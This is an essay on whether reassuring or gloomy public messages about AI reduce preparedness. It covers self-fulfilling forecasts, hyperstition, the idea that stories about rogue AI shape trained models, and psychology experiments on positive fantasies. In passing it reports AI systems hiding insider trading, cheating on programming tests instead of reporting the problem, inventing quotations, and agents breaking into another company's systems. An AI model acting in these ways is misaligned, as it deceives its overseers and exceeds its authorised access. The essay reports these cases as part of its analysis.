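# Whether optimistic public messages about AI reduce preparedness, and whether stories about AI make themselves true

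## What is claimed, and what the words mean

People who build, regulate and study artificial intelligence (AI) regularly tell the public how it will turn out. Some promise cures and rising incomes, while others warn of lost jobs, new weapons or human extinction. People disagree about who is right, and also about how such statements affect those who hear them. For example, a chief executive might say in an interview that AI will go well. A critic might reply that saying so makes a good outcome less likely, because if voters and ministers expect one, voters will not ask for laws and ministers will not pay for safety testing.

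Others bring the same charge against pessimists. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, advised readers to avoid "doomerism", which he called both false and self-fulfilling. The forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* quotes the passage and disputes the thinking behind it. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (September 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz told readers not to cower before alarming forecasts from technology executives, and to ask first who gains if the public believes them. The mathematician Olle Häggström considered both worries in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024). He wrote that misplaced optimism may lead decision-makers to press on with unsafe technology, and that misplaced pessimism may lead researchers, officials and the public to give up.

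### Four kinds of message

People disagree partly because they use the word "optimism" for quite different statements. It helps to sort messages about AI by what the speaker commits to.

| Message | What the speaker claims | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | AI will turn out well, whatever the listener does | "AI will be good for all of us, so sit back and enjoy it." |
| Benefit vision | A good future with AI would look like this (with no claim about how likely it is) | "Picture a village clinic where an AI system reads scans as well as any specialist." |
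| Efficacy message | A good outcome is possible if named people take named steps | "We can have safe AI if Parliament makes independent testing compulsory before release." |
| Warning | A bad outcome is likely or possible | "Within ten years an AI system could slip out of its makers' control." |

Reassurances, benefit visions and efficacy messages are all treated as optimism, but they differ in what they imply about the probability of a good outcome. Someone who gives a reassurance says a good outcome is likely, and equally likely whether or not the listener acts. Someone who gives an efficacy message says a good outcome is much more likely if certain steps are taken than if they are not. Someone who offers a benefit vision, such as the description of the village clinic, gives no probability. Psychologists use "efficacy" for the listener's matching belief that an action would reduce the danger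 and that they are able to take it.

The critic in the interview example objects to reassurance. She may have nothing against the clinic, and the speaker who wants compulsory testing is asking for the preparation that the critic thinks the chief executive discourages. Her complaint is therefore not an objection to the clinic, and defending optimism by pointing to the clinic does not answer it.

Real speakers mix these kinds of message. *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, warns that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. It also describes its writers as more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and says they expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids killing itself off, which is close to a benefit vision. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist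 Michael Nielsen (2024) uses "optimist" for a position that requires work, asking how civilisation can benefit from technology while supplying enough safety to flourish. His optimism is nearer to an efficacy message than to reassurance.

"Optimism" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the speed of technological development or to its consequences. Häggström notes that some writers call a person a techno-optimist for believing that technology will develop fast, and a techno-pessimist for believing that it will crawl or stall, but he uses the words for beliefs about consequences. A researcher who expects machines to surpass people within five years, and dreads it, is an optimist about speed and a pessimist about consequences. An economist who expects AI to remain a modest and useful tool is the reverse. A survey that finds the public "optimistic about AI progress" may have measured either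 kind of optimism.

In 2017 Häggström used "optimism" to mean a view rosier than the evidence allows, which makes it a mistake by definition. Someone who had good grounds for putting the chance of a good outcome at 99 per cent would not have counted as an optimist. By 2024 he had returned to ordinary usage, and he writes "overly optimistic" when he means an error. The four kinds in the table also follow ordinary usage. A reassurance may be true when it is given, whether or not it lowers anyone's guard.

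### What counts as preparedness

Preparedness consists of the measures that people and institutions take before harm occurs. For AI, the measures one could count include laws in force, public bodies with the staff and legal power to test AI systems, rules that require companies to report incidents, emergency plans and exercises that rehearse them, and budgeted money. They also include private precautions, such as a family agreeing on a password to guard against phone calls in a cloned voice, or a translator retraining before the work runs out.

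Such counts are rough. A testing body with six employees and no right of access to the systems adds one to the tally, exactly as a well-staffed body does, and a law can sit unenforced for years. Still, they record something that exists outside anyone's head. Much research on public messages measures things that lie closer to the message and further from the law:

- attitudes, such as how worried a person is about AI;
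- stated policy support, such as telling an interviewer that one favours licences for AI developers;
- behaviour, such as writing to a representative, giving money or taking a precaution at home;
- enacted policy, such as a statute, a budget line or a new agency.

Preparedness includes precautions at home and enacted policy that deals with the danger. A letter to a representative is an attempt to obtain preparedness. Worry and stated support are at most causes of it, and they are only loosely connected to it. A voter can favour AI licensing but never raise it with a candidate. A legislature can ignore a large majority, or pass a technical law that most voters have never heard of.

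Studies rarely measure more than one of these. Survey experiments randomly assign different texts to respondents and compare their answers. They can show convincingly that a text changed attitudes or stated support, but not that it changed a law. Historical cases show what governments did, but seldom how much a particular message contributed. If an experiment finds that reassurance makes people less worried, the critic still needs evidence for the remaining links in the claim.

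### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The idea that a forecast can change its own chances of coming true is much older than the dispute about AI. The sociologist Robert Merton gave it its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which explains it with an invented example. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing and holds a large part of its resources in liquid form but, like any bank, it cannot repay every depositor at once. When a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queues alarm other depositors, and the withdrawals ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived for years.

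Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start but becomes true because people act on it. In his story, whoever started the rumour can later point to the bank's closed doors as proof that they were right all along. Merton thought this pattern was peculiar to human affairs, and contrasted it with Halley's comet, because predictions about the comet don't affect its orbit.

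In a footnote, he called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", meaning a forecast that changes behaviour in a way that makes it fail. A plainer term is self-defeating forecast, one whose publication makes the forecast outcome less likely. Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome more likely, and in this broader sense the forecast need not have been false to begin with.

In the opening dispute, the critic argues that the chief executive's forecast is self-defeating, because telling people that AI will go well makes it go worse. Amodei accuses the pessimists of making a self-fulfilling forecast. A warning can also defeat itself, and the person who gives it usually hopes that it will. If a government hears that AI may cause a disaster, acts, and prevents it, the warning will look like a false alarm to anyone who checks only whether the disaster came. A forecaster's record of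 hits and misses is therefore weak evidence of how the forecasts affected events.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the Oxford sociologist Michael Biggs (2009) defines the concept narrowly. Beliefs, including false ones, have consequences all the time, but he counts only consequences that bring reality into line with the belief. He adds a condition he finds implicit in Merton, that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief helped produce the result. In a bank run, for example, the depositors think they escaped a failing bank. Biggs also stresses that self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to demonstrate empirically, because the investigator has to show that the outcome would not have happened anyway.

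Some forecasts about AI resemble the bank and others are closer to the comet. Häggström separates pessimism about whether researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment from pessimism about whether humanity can collectively decide not to build an AI that might destroy it. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users intend and avoids harmful aims.) A collective decision depends on trust, because a company or country that expects its rivals to race ahead has less reason to hold back. Despair about coordination can therefore destroy coordination, much as the rumour destroyed the bank. Häggström allows that gloom about the technical problem may demoralise some researchers, but he thinks this effect is much smaller because they would still find the problem fascinating. His distinction looks right, and it implies that a general verdict on "optimism"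 or "pessimism" will be too coarse, because forecasts differ in whether their outcomes depend on people's expectations of one another.

### Where hyperstition comes from

The popular word for these effects in discussions of AI is *hyperstition*, a blend of "hyper" and "superstition". It comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, a collective of theorists and artists that Sadie Plant founded at Warwick University in England in 1995. The philosopher Nick Land became its leading figure after she left. The group mixed philosophy with science fiction, dance music and the occult, drifted away from the university, and dissolved in the early 2000s.

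Ccru's *Glossary* defines hyperstition as an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", through fictions that work as "time-travelling potentials". It adds that hyperstition intensifies coincidences and calls to the Old Ones, the monstrous gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Other entries cover demons, frog-warriors and Axsys, the "first true AI", and the group lists itself as a hyperstitional entity. It is hard to tell how much of this anyone meant literally, and the uncertainty was part of the performance.

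Land gave a soberer account in an interview with the scholar Delphi Carstens (2013), *Delphi Carstens Hyperstition Tedx*, where he defined hyperstition as "the experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". Unlike superstitions, which are merely false beliefs, hyperstitions help to cause their own reality. His examples are economic confidence; the fictional idea of cyberspace, which attracted the investment that then built it; and the belief that Jerusalem is a holy city with a special destiny, which brought it the cultural and political attention that made it one. Land conceded that the process needs "favorable" circumstances whose nature remains to be investigated. This is a large gap, because science fiction is full of inventions that nobody ever built, and the theory offers no way of telling in advance which fictions will succeed.

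Hyperstition differs from Merton's bank run in two ways. First, a hyperstition can begin as an open fiction and be spread on purpose, whereas Merton's depositors sincerely believe something false and, if Biggs is right, do not understand their own part in the result. Second, a bank run is ordinary cause and effect, as the magazine 421.news explains: the imagined run comes first and the real one follows. The Ccru pictured the imagined thing reaching back from the future to bring about its own beginning, as in the film *The Terminator*. The dispute about AI does not require this time travel. Without it, a hyperstition is an idea or fiction that helps to make itself real by being believed and acted on.

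The word "hyperstition" reached people who work on AI by several routes. *Lemurian Time War by Ccru*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, introduced the group to readers and remarked on how familiar its ideas felt there. The post's example was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Zoda (2021) devoted a thesis chapter to the same thought experiment under the heading of hyperstition. By 2024 the term was appearing in research on language models, the AI systems that produce text. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the researcher asked Anthropic's model Claude about hyperstition and the Ccru, and Claude described their own conversation as a possible case of hyperstition.

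By 2025, "hyperstition" was being used as a verb. The blog post *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the blogger Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander, reports some critics' claim that too much talk of dangerous AI might "hyperstition" it into existence. Siskind belongs to the group behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario that drew this accusation. He and his colleagues had answered sceptically, joking that if the critics were right, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve alignment. Aaron Silverbook then asked for money to produce about five thousand such novels, and Siskind's grants programme gave him $5,000.

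Academic writers describe similar effects, sometimes under other names. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses "sociotechnical fictions" for speculative claims about AI as broadly capable as humans that are taken as fact and so help bring the technology about. This is closer to Merton's account than to Land's, because the fictions work only while people mistake them for fact.

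### Through people or through models

Two mechanisms now go by the same name. In the older one, people hear a story about AI, believe it, and respond by investing, racing, legislating or despairing. The newer one comes from how companies train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which includes novels, film scripts, news and forum arguments about AI. In post-training, developers train the model further to behave in chosen ways, for instance by giving it examples of good answers or rewarding the answers they prefer. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training a model on text describing badly behaved AI makes the model behave worse.

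*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* uses the word only for this narrow claim. The author accepts that pretraining shapes a model's behaviour in general, but doubts that stories about rebellious machines matter most. The post also objects on political grounds that if writing about dangerous AI causes dangerous AI, blame shifts from the companies that train the models to their critics, who come under pressure to keep quiet.

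*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the term more loosely, to any narrative that passes from published text into later models. Its most striking example is an eye disease that academics made up in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Language models later presented it to users as a real disorder, which shows how little text it can take to plant a falsehood. But the models only repeated the fiction; they did not make it true. For the hypothesis about misalignment to hold, reading about treacherous machines must make a model more treacherous.

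The mechanisms also call for different remedies. A developer can add stories to a model's training set or remove them, whether or not any human reader believed them, but nobody can control what voters, investors or ministers read in the same way.

The dispute involves three separate questions. Does reassurance lower preparedness, as the critic says? Is optimism valuable even if nobody acts on it soon, as a defender of the village clinic might say? And when stories about AI come true, does that happen through the people who believe them or through the models trained on them?

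## The argument against reassurance and the argument for optimism

In 2023 the writer Karl von Wendt argued against optimism about AI by contrasting AI with a start-up company. A founder has to convince herself that her company will work, so she gives encouraging signs more weight than discouraging ones, a habit von Wendt admitted to sharing. This does little damage in business, because a founder loses some money and a few years if her company fails but may earn many times what she put in if it succeeds. Von Wendt argued that AI's potential downside outweighs its upside, and is so large that a founder's way of thinking is wrong for it.

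The comparison with a start-up needs correcting, because the possible gains from AI are large too. The difference is that some of the losses from AI would be permanent. A failed founder can try again, and an investor can spread her money over fifty companies, but humanity can't recover from extinction or spread that risk over many attempts. Most of the gains could be delayed without being lost. A cure that arrived five years late would still help later patients, but not those who died in the meantime, and those patients are central to the case against delay.

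Von Wendt also worried that optimism spreads to politicians. A researcher may study the evidence for years before deciding that the danger is small. A minister who hears her adopts the conclusion without the evidence or the doubts. He also has reason to welcome it, because it means he does not have to spend money or pass difficult legislation.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who held with Quintin Pope that alignment is easy, replied that von Wendt had misunderstood the word "optimism". She and Pope used it for a belief about how hard alignment is, together with a few ethical and political values, rather than for a mood or a habit of looking on the bright side. She thought she was at least as well placed to judge as the safety researchers who disagreed, and she suspected that pessimists are more likely to go into safety research. According to a reply in the same exchange, people in these debates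 call themselves pessimistic all the time without anyone objecting. Von Wendt granted that Belrose's definition was possible, but said he would have expected a balanced view to come with more caveats.

Belrose has the stronger argument about the word "bias", since a belief can be optimistic without being biased. But her reply is about the speaker's reasons for optimism and doesn't address von Wendt's worry about how politicians will respond to it. A sincere belief backed by good evidence can make a minister less vigilant just as effectively as wishful thinking can.

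### When good news sends people elsewhere

In November 2025 the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso published "Alignment will happen by default. What's next?", a post that shows what someone may do with an optimistic conclusion. He argued that language models had turned out much better behaved than the older theory of rebellious machines predicted. He found it hard to make them dishonest through instructions alone. In one experiment a model playing a stock trader had bought shares on inside information and covered it up, but its simulated colleagues had been pressing it for results, and Garriga-Alonso thought it had guessed what they wanted. This behavior almost disappeared when the experimenters' instructions strongly discouraged it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and he knew of no case where that reasoning contained a plan to take over the world. He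 expected developers to use each well-behaved model to help train the next.

He concluded that existing methods would probably be enough. He thought researchers should still take the obvious precautions and watch for warning signs, but could turn their attention to other problems, such as factory farming, the welfare of AI systems themselves, bioterrorism, and the danger that one person could use AI to seize permanent power. He left his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. His new figure assumed no further progress on alignment.

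The post therefore combines reassurance about one danger with warnings about several others. Readers who take all of it seriously might support more spending on defences against engineered diseases, which is also a form of preparedness, but those who see only the title would get only the reassurance.

Other researchers disputed the evidence. In *Will we get alignment by default?*, a recorded debate, Simon Lermen told Garriga-Alonso that current methods are too weak to work on far more capable systems, and that humanity may get only one attempt. Commenters on the post reported models that invented quotations and then defended them. One cited Anthropic's own figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time even when instructed to report the problem instead. Garriga-Alonso answered that much of this looked more like incompetence than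 deceit, but conceded that nobody yet knew whether models would still behave well once they could keep learning after release. He was writing before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

Nielsen makes an objection that would hold even if Garriga-Alonso were right about alignment. He writes that some people persuade themselves that AI systems will not go rogue and infer that superintelligent AI will be safe. This does not follow, because whoever commands an obedient and enormously powerful system could use it to do enormous harm. Garriga-Alonso's list shows that he did not make this mistake, but a politician who heard that "alignment is solved" easily could.

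Moving effort away from a problem is correct when an extra person or pound would prevent more harm elsewhere. An unlikely danger may still deserve work if the loss would be vast and few people are working on it, while a likely one may not if nobody knows how to reduce it. The decision also depends on whether the effort could return in time. *Different senses of alignment by default* applies this test to law. In one case it considers, existing legal frameworks are nearly sufficient, so governments need only moderate measures such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. That case is much more plausible if problems appear gradually, which would give rules time to adapt, than if they appear suddenly.

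By that test, an individual researcher can reasonably act on less evidence than a government can, so the same estimate can justify Garriga-Alonso's resignation without justifying the closure of a government testing body. If he turns out to be wrong and the signs come slowly, he can go back to alignment within weeks. A government that closes its testing body loses trained staff and legal powers that took years to build up.

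### Why describe a good future at all

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is a long description of what could go right with AI. Amodei imagines millions of copies of AI systems that are more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He suggests that within five to ten years they could defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty, and revive liberal democracy. He presents this as the world "if everything goes right" and does not claim that it is likely. In the terms used here, it is a benefit vision.

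He begins by explaining why he had said so little about this before. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, but people's choices could greatly change the risks, so talking about risks would accomplish more. He also thought companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology, and he disliked hearing AI leaders speak like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he found that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made listeners take the whole subject less seriously and brought in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable.

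Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thought that people need something to fight for as well as something to fear. The prospect of an outcome in which everyone gains might persuade them to put their quarrels aside and face the dangers together. This answers most of his earlier objections, but the one about market forces still partly holds. If the benefits are coming anyway, describing them does not bring them closer, so the description is useful only if it makes people more willing to deal with the risks. Amodei writes at the end that the good world will take "a huge amount of effort and struggle", and that everyone, including AI companies, must contribute. He does not say who should do what, so this is still not an efficacy message. He did make a specific proposal in September 2026, that the industry slow down.

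*Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same reticence. It recalls that the early AI safety movement talked about colonising the universe, and argues that the movement's visions shrank as the technology came closer. People who expected extinction concentrated on preventing it. Those who worked on policy avoided science-fiction topics so as not to look strange, and advances in machine learning drew researchers towards practical experiments. Popular culture is gloomy for a simpler reason. Films need conflict, so one about an AI system improving a hospital would be hard to sell.

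In 2015, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord named this neglected side of the subject "existential hope", meaning the chance of an event that would leave the world's long-term prospects far better than before. It is the counterpart of existential risk, the chance of an event that would ruin those prospects. The idea does not depend on good odds, because someone can think such an event unlikely and still find it worth making slightly more likely.

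Nielsen came to his version of optimism through a personal crisis. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and later doubted that he should have. He considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, and taking his book on neural networks offline. He still believes the danger is real. He expects that science, under present institutions, will one day discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that a small group could use to do catastrophic harm.

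He also explains why it is hard to argue for such dangers in the usual way. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. A really convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster it describes. And people who can imagine a detailed route are reluctant to publish it. A writer who describes benefits faces none of these obstacles. Amodei can go through diseases and laboratory techniques, and he says he included so much detail because a concrete picture advances discussion more than an abstract one. Good futures may therefore look more concrete in writing than bad ones for reasons unrelated to how likely they are.

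### What a vision can do without a plan

Defenders of optimism argue that it can be useful even when it doesn't tell anyone what to do next. They give several arguments, which involve different mechanisms, and some are more convincing than others.

One argument for optimism is that a vision gives people an aim. Someone who wants only to avoid catastrophe has no way to choose among the futures that avoid it. Humanity might survive whether one company owns all the powerful AI systems or everyone can use them, and people need some idea of a good life to prefer one of these worlds to the other. Amodei suggests, for example, that AI could help people claim every public benefit the law entitles them to. An official who can't act on that idea yet might remember it when she decides what to fund. But people disagree about aims, and Amodei accepts that his vision reflects political choices that some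 readers will reject.

Another argument for optimism is that hope keeps people working. In *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, an Anthropic employee wrote that despair is neither useful nor worth having for its own sake, and offered colleagues some reasons for encouragement. For example, methods for making language models helpful and harmless were working better than he had expected, and developers could test a model during training and stop if the results looked dangerous. He ended by telling readers to get back to work. Garriga-Alonso assessed the models similarly but reached the opposite practical conclusion, because he thought less danger was left and the work was mostly done. The Anthropic employee still found the situation "very scary indeed" and hoped that work would help. Encouragement about what work can achieve seems to sustain effort, unless it persuades people that no more work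 is needed.

Defenders also expect a shared vision to make cooperation more attractive. Suppose that two companies are racing to build the same system. If the winner takes everything, each loses badly by pausing for safety tests. If the gains are enormous and both will share in them, either company loses little by pausing, and both would lose a great deal in a disaster. Describing the second situation may help rivals see their common interest, and it may also counter the pessimism about coordination that worries Häggström. But the description has to say that the gains will be shared, because promising enormous gains without saying who will get them gives each company a reason to race faster.

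The remaining claim is that picturing a good future helps people see what they could lose. Amodei calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, so the prospect of that future is a reason to take them seriously. Someone who has pictured the village clinic has one more thing to protect, but also one more reason to be impatient, because caution delays the clinic.

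None of these mechanisms requires anyone to believe that a good outcome is likely. They support benefit visions, and encouragement also supports efficacy messages, but none of them supports reassurance.

### Altman and Andreessen

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) comes much closer to reassurance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses "singularity" to mean a point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms the world. He writes that this process has already begun and has so far been less weird than one might expect. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also says that people can adapt to almost anything, that the world will grow richer, and that "we will figure out new things to do". He thinks living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

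Altman also writes of "serious challenges", and says that the technical and social safety problems have to be solved. He proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and keeping any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it. He expects some things to go badly wrong. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) left all of this out when it summed up the essay's thesis as "AI is all upside". The same article puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000.

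In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more careful complaint. He found much to like in Altman's essay but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. The essay's wording partly supports Mowshowitz. Altman makes firm predictions about adaptation and prosperity, but he offers only what the best path to safety "might be" and assigns no one to carry it out. A reader can finish the essay aware that alignment must be solved but fairly sure that somebody will solve it. Altman's confidence also seems to have lasted. In July 2026, with the Hugging Face breach in the news, Fortune reported that he was looking past superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade, to whatever comes after it.

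*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the bolder claim that more technology can solve any material problem, whether natural or technological in origin. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, denies being a utopian and says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". He does not tell readers to be passive. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls such preventable deaths a form of murder.

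Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" calls for people to remove obstacles, among which he counts much of what others would call preparation. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduced his list of the names used by what he says is a sixty-year campaign that has demoralised society. They include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also called himself a techno-optimist, but said that techno-optimists have to work for a good future instead of announcing that it is bound to come.

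Altman and Andreessen could therefore reduce preparedness in different ways. Altman's tone may lead people to think the danger is small. People who accept Andreessen's argument may still think the danger is considerable but oppose safety laws because they now believe those laws cause deaths.

### A rule for deciding when to prepare

A little arithmetic makes these differences easier to see. Suppose that a person or government is considering some precaution and knows four things:

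- *p*, the chance of harm, as the person or government believes it to be;
- *q*, the share of the harm that the precaution would avert;
- *L*, the size of the loss if the harm happens without the precaution;
- *c*, the cost of the precaution.

The precaution is worth its cost when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. The left-hand side is the loss the precaution prevents on average. All the figures below are invented, with *L* set at 100 and *c* at 2.

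| What the government believes | *p* | *q* | *p* × *q* × *L* | Decision when *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 10% | 30% | 3 | Prepare |
| After a reassurance | 5% | 30% | 1.5 | Do not prepare |
| After the reassurance and an efficacy message | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | Prepare |
| In despair | 40% | 4% | 1.6 | Do not prepare |

The second row is the critic's case. Reassurance halves the danger the government believes it faces, so it drops a precaution it would have taken. In the third row the government is just as reassured, but it prepares because somebody has shown it that the precaution works better than it thought. The last row is the pessimist's version of the critic's mistake. The government thinks harm is four times as likely as it did at the start, but it does nothing because it has concluded that almost nothing would help.

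Reassurance changes the decision only if it lowers *p* below a threshold, which with these figures is 2/30, or about 6.7 per cent. If a government's estimate fell from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, it would be far calmer but would still prepare. It would stop preparing if its estimate fell from 8 per cent to 5 per cent, even though it would feel little calmer.

Descriptions of AI's benefits can change the other two terms, *L* and *c*. If the reassured government in the second row reads about cured diseases and decides that a catastrophe would destroy more than it had realised, *L* might rise to 150. The result would then be 2.25, and the government would prepare. But it may also decide that precautions delay the cures, and if that raises *c* from 2 to 3, it will not prepare. Amodei hopes for the first effect, and Andreessen argues for the second. A description of a good future can have either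 effect, and the description alone doesn't determine which will be larger.

The rule treats preparation as a yes-or-no choice, but governments mostly decide how much to prepare and how soon. It assumes that whoever pays the cost also suffers the loss, but a company that delays a product bears the cost while the public bears most of the danger. It treats *q* as fixed, although a country's safety rules may achieve little unless its rivals adopt similar ones, so *q* depends on what each country expects the others to do. It also omits the value of waiting to learn more and the chance that waiting will make preparation impossible.

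People also don't calculate like this. They may ignore a reassurance from someone selling the product, or become more suspicious. A warning that makes the danger sound both likely and unstoppable can raise *p* and lower *q* at once. Some experiments also suggest that imagining success can reduce the effort people put into achieving it, which would be an effect on their energy rather than on any of the four terms. The rule describes how a sensible listener would act on a changed belief, but experiments are needed to find out how real listeners respond.

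It does show a gap in the critic's argument. If the reassurance is true and the chance of harm really is 5 per cent, the government in the second row is right to do nothing, because it would be spending 2 to avert an average loss of 1.5. Good news that is true should reduce preparation. To object to the reassurance, the critic has to show that it is overconfident, meaning that the true chance of harm is higher than the speaker claims, or at least that the speaker is far surer than the evidence allows.

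It is reasonable to suspect the motives of people on both sides, but those suspicions do not determine the value of *p*. Altman and Andreessen have money at stake, and Amodei concedes that executives who dwell on benefits can look as if they are promoting their own investments. Garriga-Alonso points out that people who work on a danger have an incentive to exaggerate it.

Von Wendt's point about the gamble does help the critic here. In the example, a government that prepares for a harm that would never have happened wastes 2. A government that fails to prepare for a certain harm loses a net 28, because preparing would have averted 30 and used up 2. When nobody knows *p* and the mistakes are this unequal, there is a case for preparing. Andreessen would dispute the figures before the reasoning. If slowing AI leads to as many deaths as he believes, *c* is far higher than 2, and preparing needlessly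 may be the worse mistake. Much of the disagreement over optimism is about *c* as well as *p*, and it would go more smoothly if the participants said so.

### Whether to shade a sincere belief

Suppose the critic is right about the effects, and a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent will cause a government to drop a useful precaution. If that is what she believes, should she say 10? A gloomier colleague who believes the risk is 40 per cent faces a similar temptation to say 15, because he fears that the higher figure will make people give up.

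The case for shading estimates, that lives matter more than the accuracy of an interview, is weaker than it looks because the speaker has to be right about both the danger and how her audience will respond to a false figure. The audience's response is at least as hard to predict as the danger. Shading also tends to stop working once listeners learn that experts adjust their estimates for effect, because they will adjust the estimates back, including those of honest experts. And officials need several independent judgements to discover that one is wrong. If every researcher has moved her figure towards whatever she thinks will do the public good, officials can learn very little from their agreement.

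Speakers have to choose what to talk about, though, and that choice need not be dishonest. Amodei spoke mostly about risks for years because he thought it would do more good, and then he published his reasons. One way to tell whether a speaker is selecting or deceiving is to ask whether she could say what she is doing without spoiling the effect. Amodei could, but the colleague who says 15 per cent and believes 40 could not, because his figure encourages people only while they think it is his real opinion.

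A reader of *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* asked its author for a second list, of truths he had left out because they did not encourage hope. He replied that he had not selected his points that way, and that hope is an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them. He still offered some discouraging opinions. He found a 10 per cent chance of AI taking control from humanity less credible than a 90 per cent chance. He also gave researchers no better than a 40 per cent chance of understanding the inner workings of AI models well enough, and soon enough, to prevent a catastrophe. Even if every statement in the essay was sincere, someone who had read only the essay would probably have thought him more optimistic than that, so the second list was worth asking for.

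Von Wendt asked Belrose for caveats, which she could have added without misstating or changing her view. A researcher whose estimate is 5 per cent can give the figure, say how unsure of it she is, and explain which precautions would still be worth taking if she is right. In the invented example, that is enough to make the government prepare. This approach is honest only if the precautions are as effective as she claims, because a speaker can exaggerate *q* as easily as *p*.

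## Experiments on positive thinking and hopeful messages outside AI

Psychologists have tested how people respond to positive and negative images of the future, mostly with students, patients and members of the public who were thinking about jobs, exams, illness or the climate. Some results support critics of reassurance, but the best-known ones raise a problem for benefit visions, which seemed from the arguments to be the easiest kind of optimism to defend.

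### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguished expectations from fantasies, which people often lump together as positive thinking. They define an expectation as a judgement that a desired event is likely, and a fantasy as a stream of images of the event, with no judgement about its likelihood. A graduate may put her chance of a good job at 30 per cent and still often enjoy imagining her first day at the office.

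They predicted that expecting success and fantasizing about it would have opposite results. Expectations rest largely on past performance, so a person who expects to succeed usually has good reason to make an effort. Pleasant fantasies let people enjoy success before they have earned it and overlook the work and setbacks on the way.

To test this, Oettingen and Mayer measured expectations and fantasies in four groups and checked weeks or months later how each person had fared. In one study, 83 men about to finish their degrees in Munich rated their chance of finding an adequate job, wrote down their positive and negative daydreams about starting work, and reported how often they had each kind. Two years later, the researchers traced 40 of the men. Those with mostly pleasant daydreams had sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less.

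In the other studies, participants finished short stories about themselves and rated how pleasant their thoughts had been. For instance, students with a crush imagined a possible rival walking into a party, and patients about to have a hip replaced imagined walking to the hospital shop for a newspaper. One patient pictured going down the stairs easily and without help, while another worried about how to open the door while holding a cane.

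The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to +1. In the two middle columns, Oettingen and Mayer adjusted each habit for the other. The last column gives the unadjusted correlation for fantasies.

| People followed up | Outcome | Expecting success | Pleasant fantasies | Pleasant fantasies, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 graduates | Job offers within two years | +0.41 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
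| 83 students with a crush | Relationship within five months | +0.55 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 117 psychology students | Change in course grade over six weeks | +0.21 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 51 hip patients | Movement of the joint two weeks after surgery | +0.27 | −0.43 | −0.37 |

The signs are the same in all four groups, but the unadjusted figures in the last column are weaker than those in the column before it. People who expect success also tend to daydream happily about it, and the effects of the two habits partly cancel out. The same would probably happen with a speech that made its audience both more confident and more inclined to daydream. An unadjusted correlation of −0.10 accounts for only 1 per cent of the differences between people.

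Nobody assigned the daydreams, either. A graduate with poor prospects might daydream to console himself, in which case the prospects caused both the daydreams and the lack of offers. The hip study best withstands this objection, because the link remained after adjustment for sex, weight and the condition of the hip before surgery. Independent raters in that study also scored how idealised each patient's stories were, but those scores did not predict recovery once the analysis included the patient's own rating of how pleasant the thoughts felt. If that holds more widely, a writer who describes a perfect future can't tell from the text alone how it will affect readers' effort.

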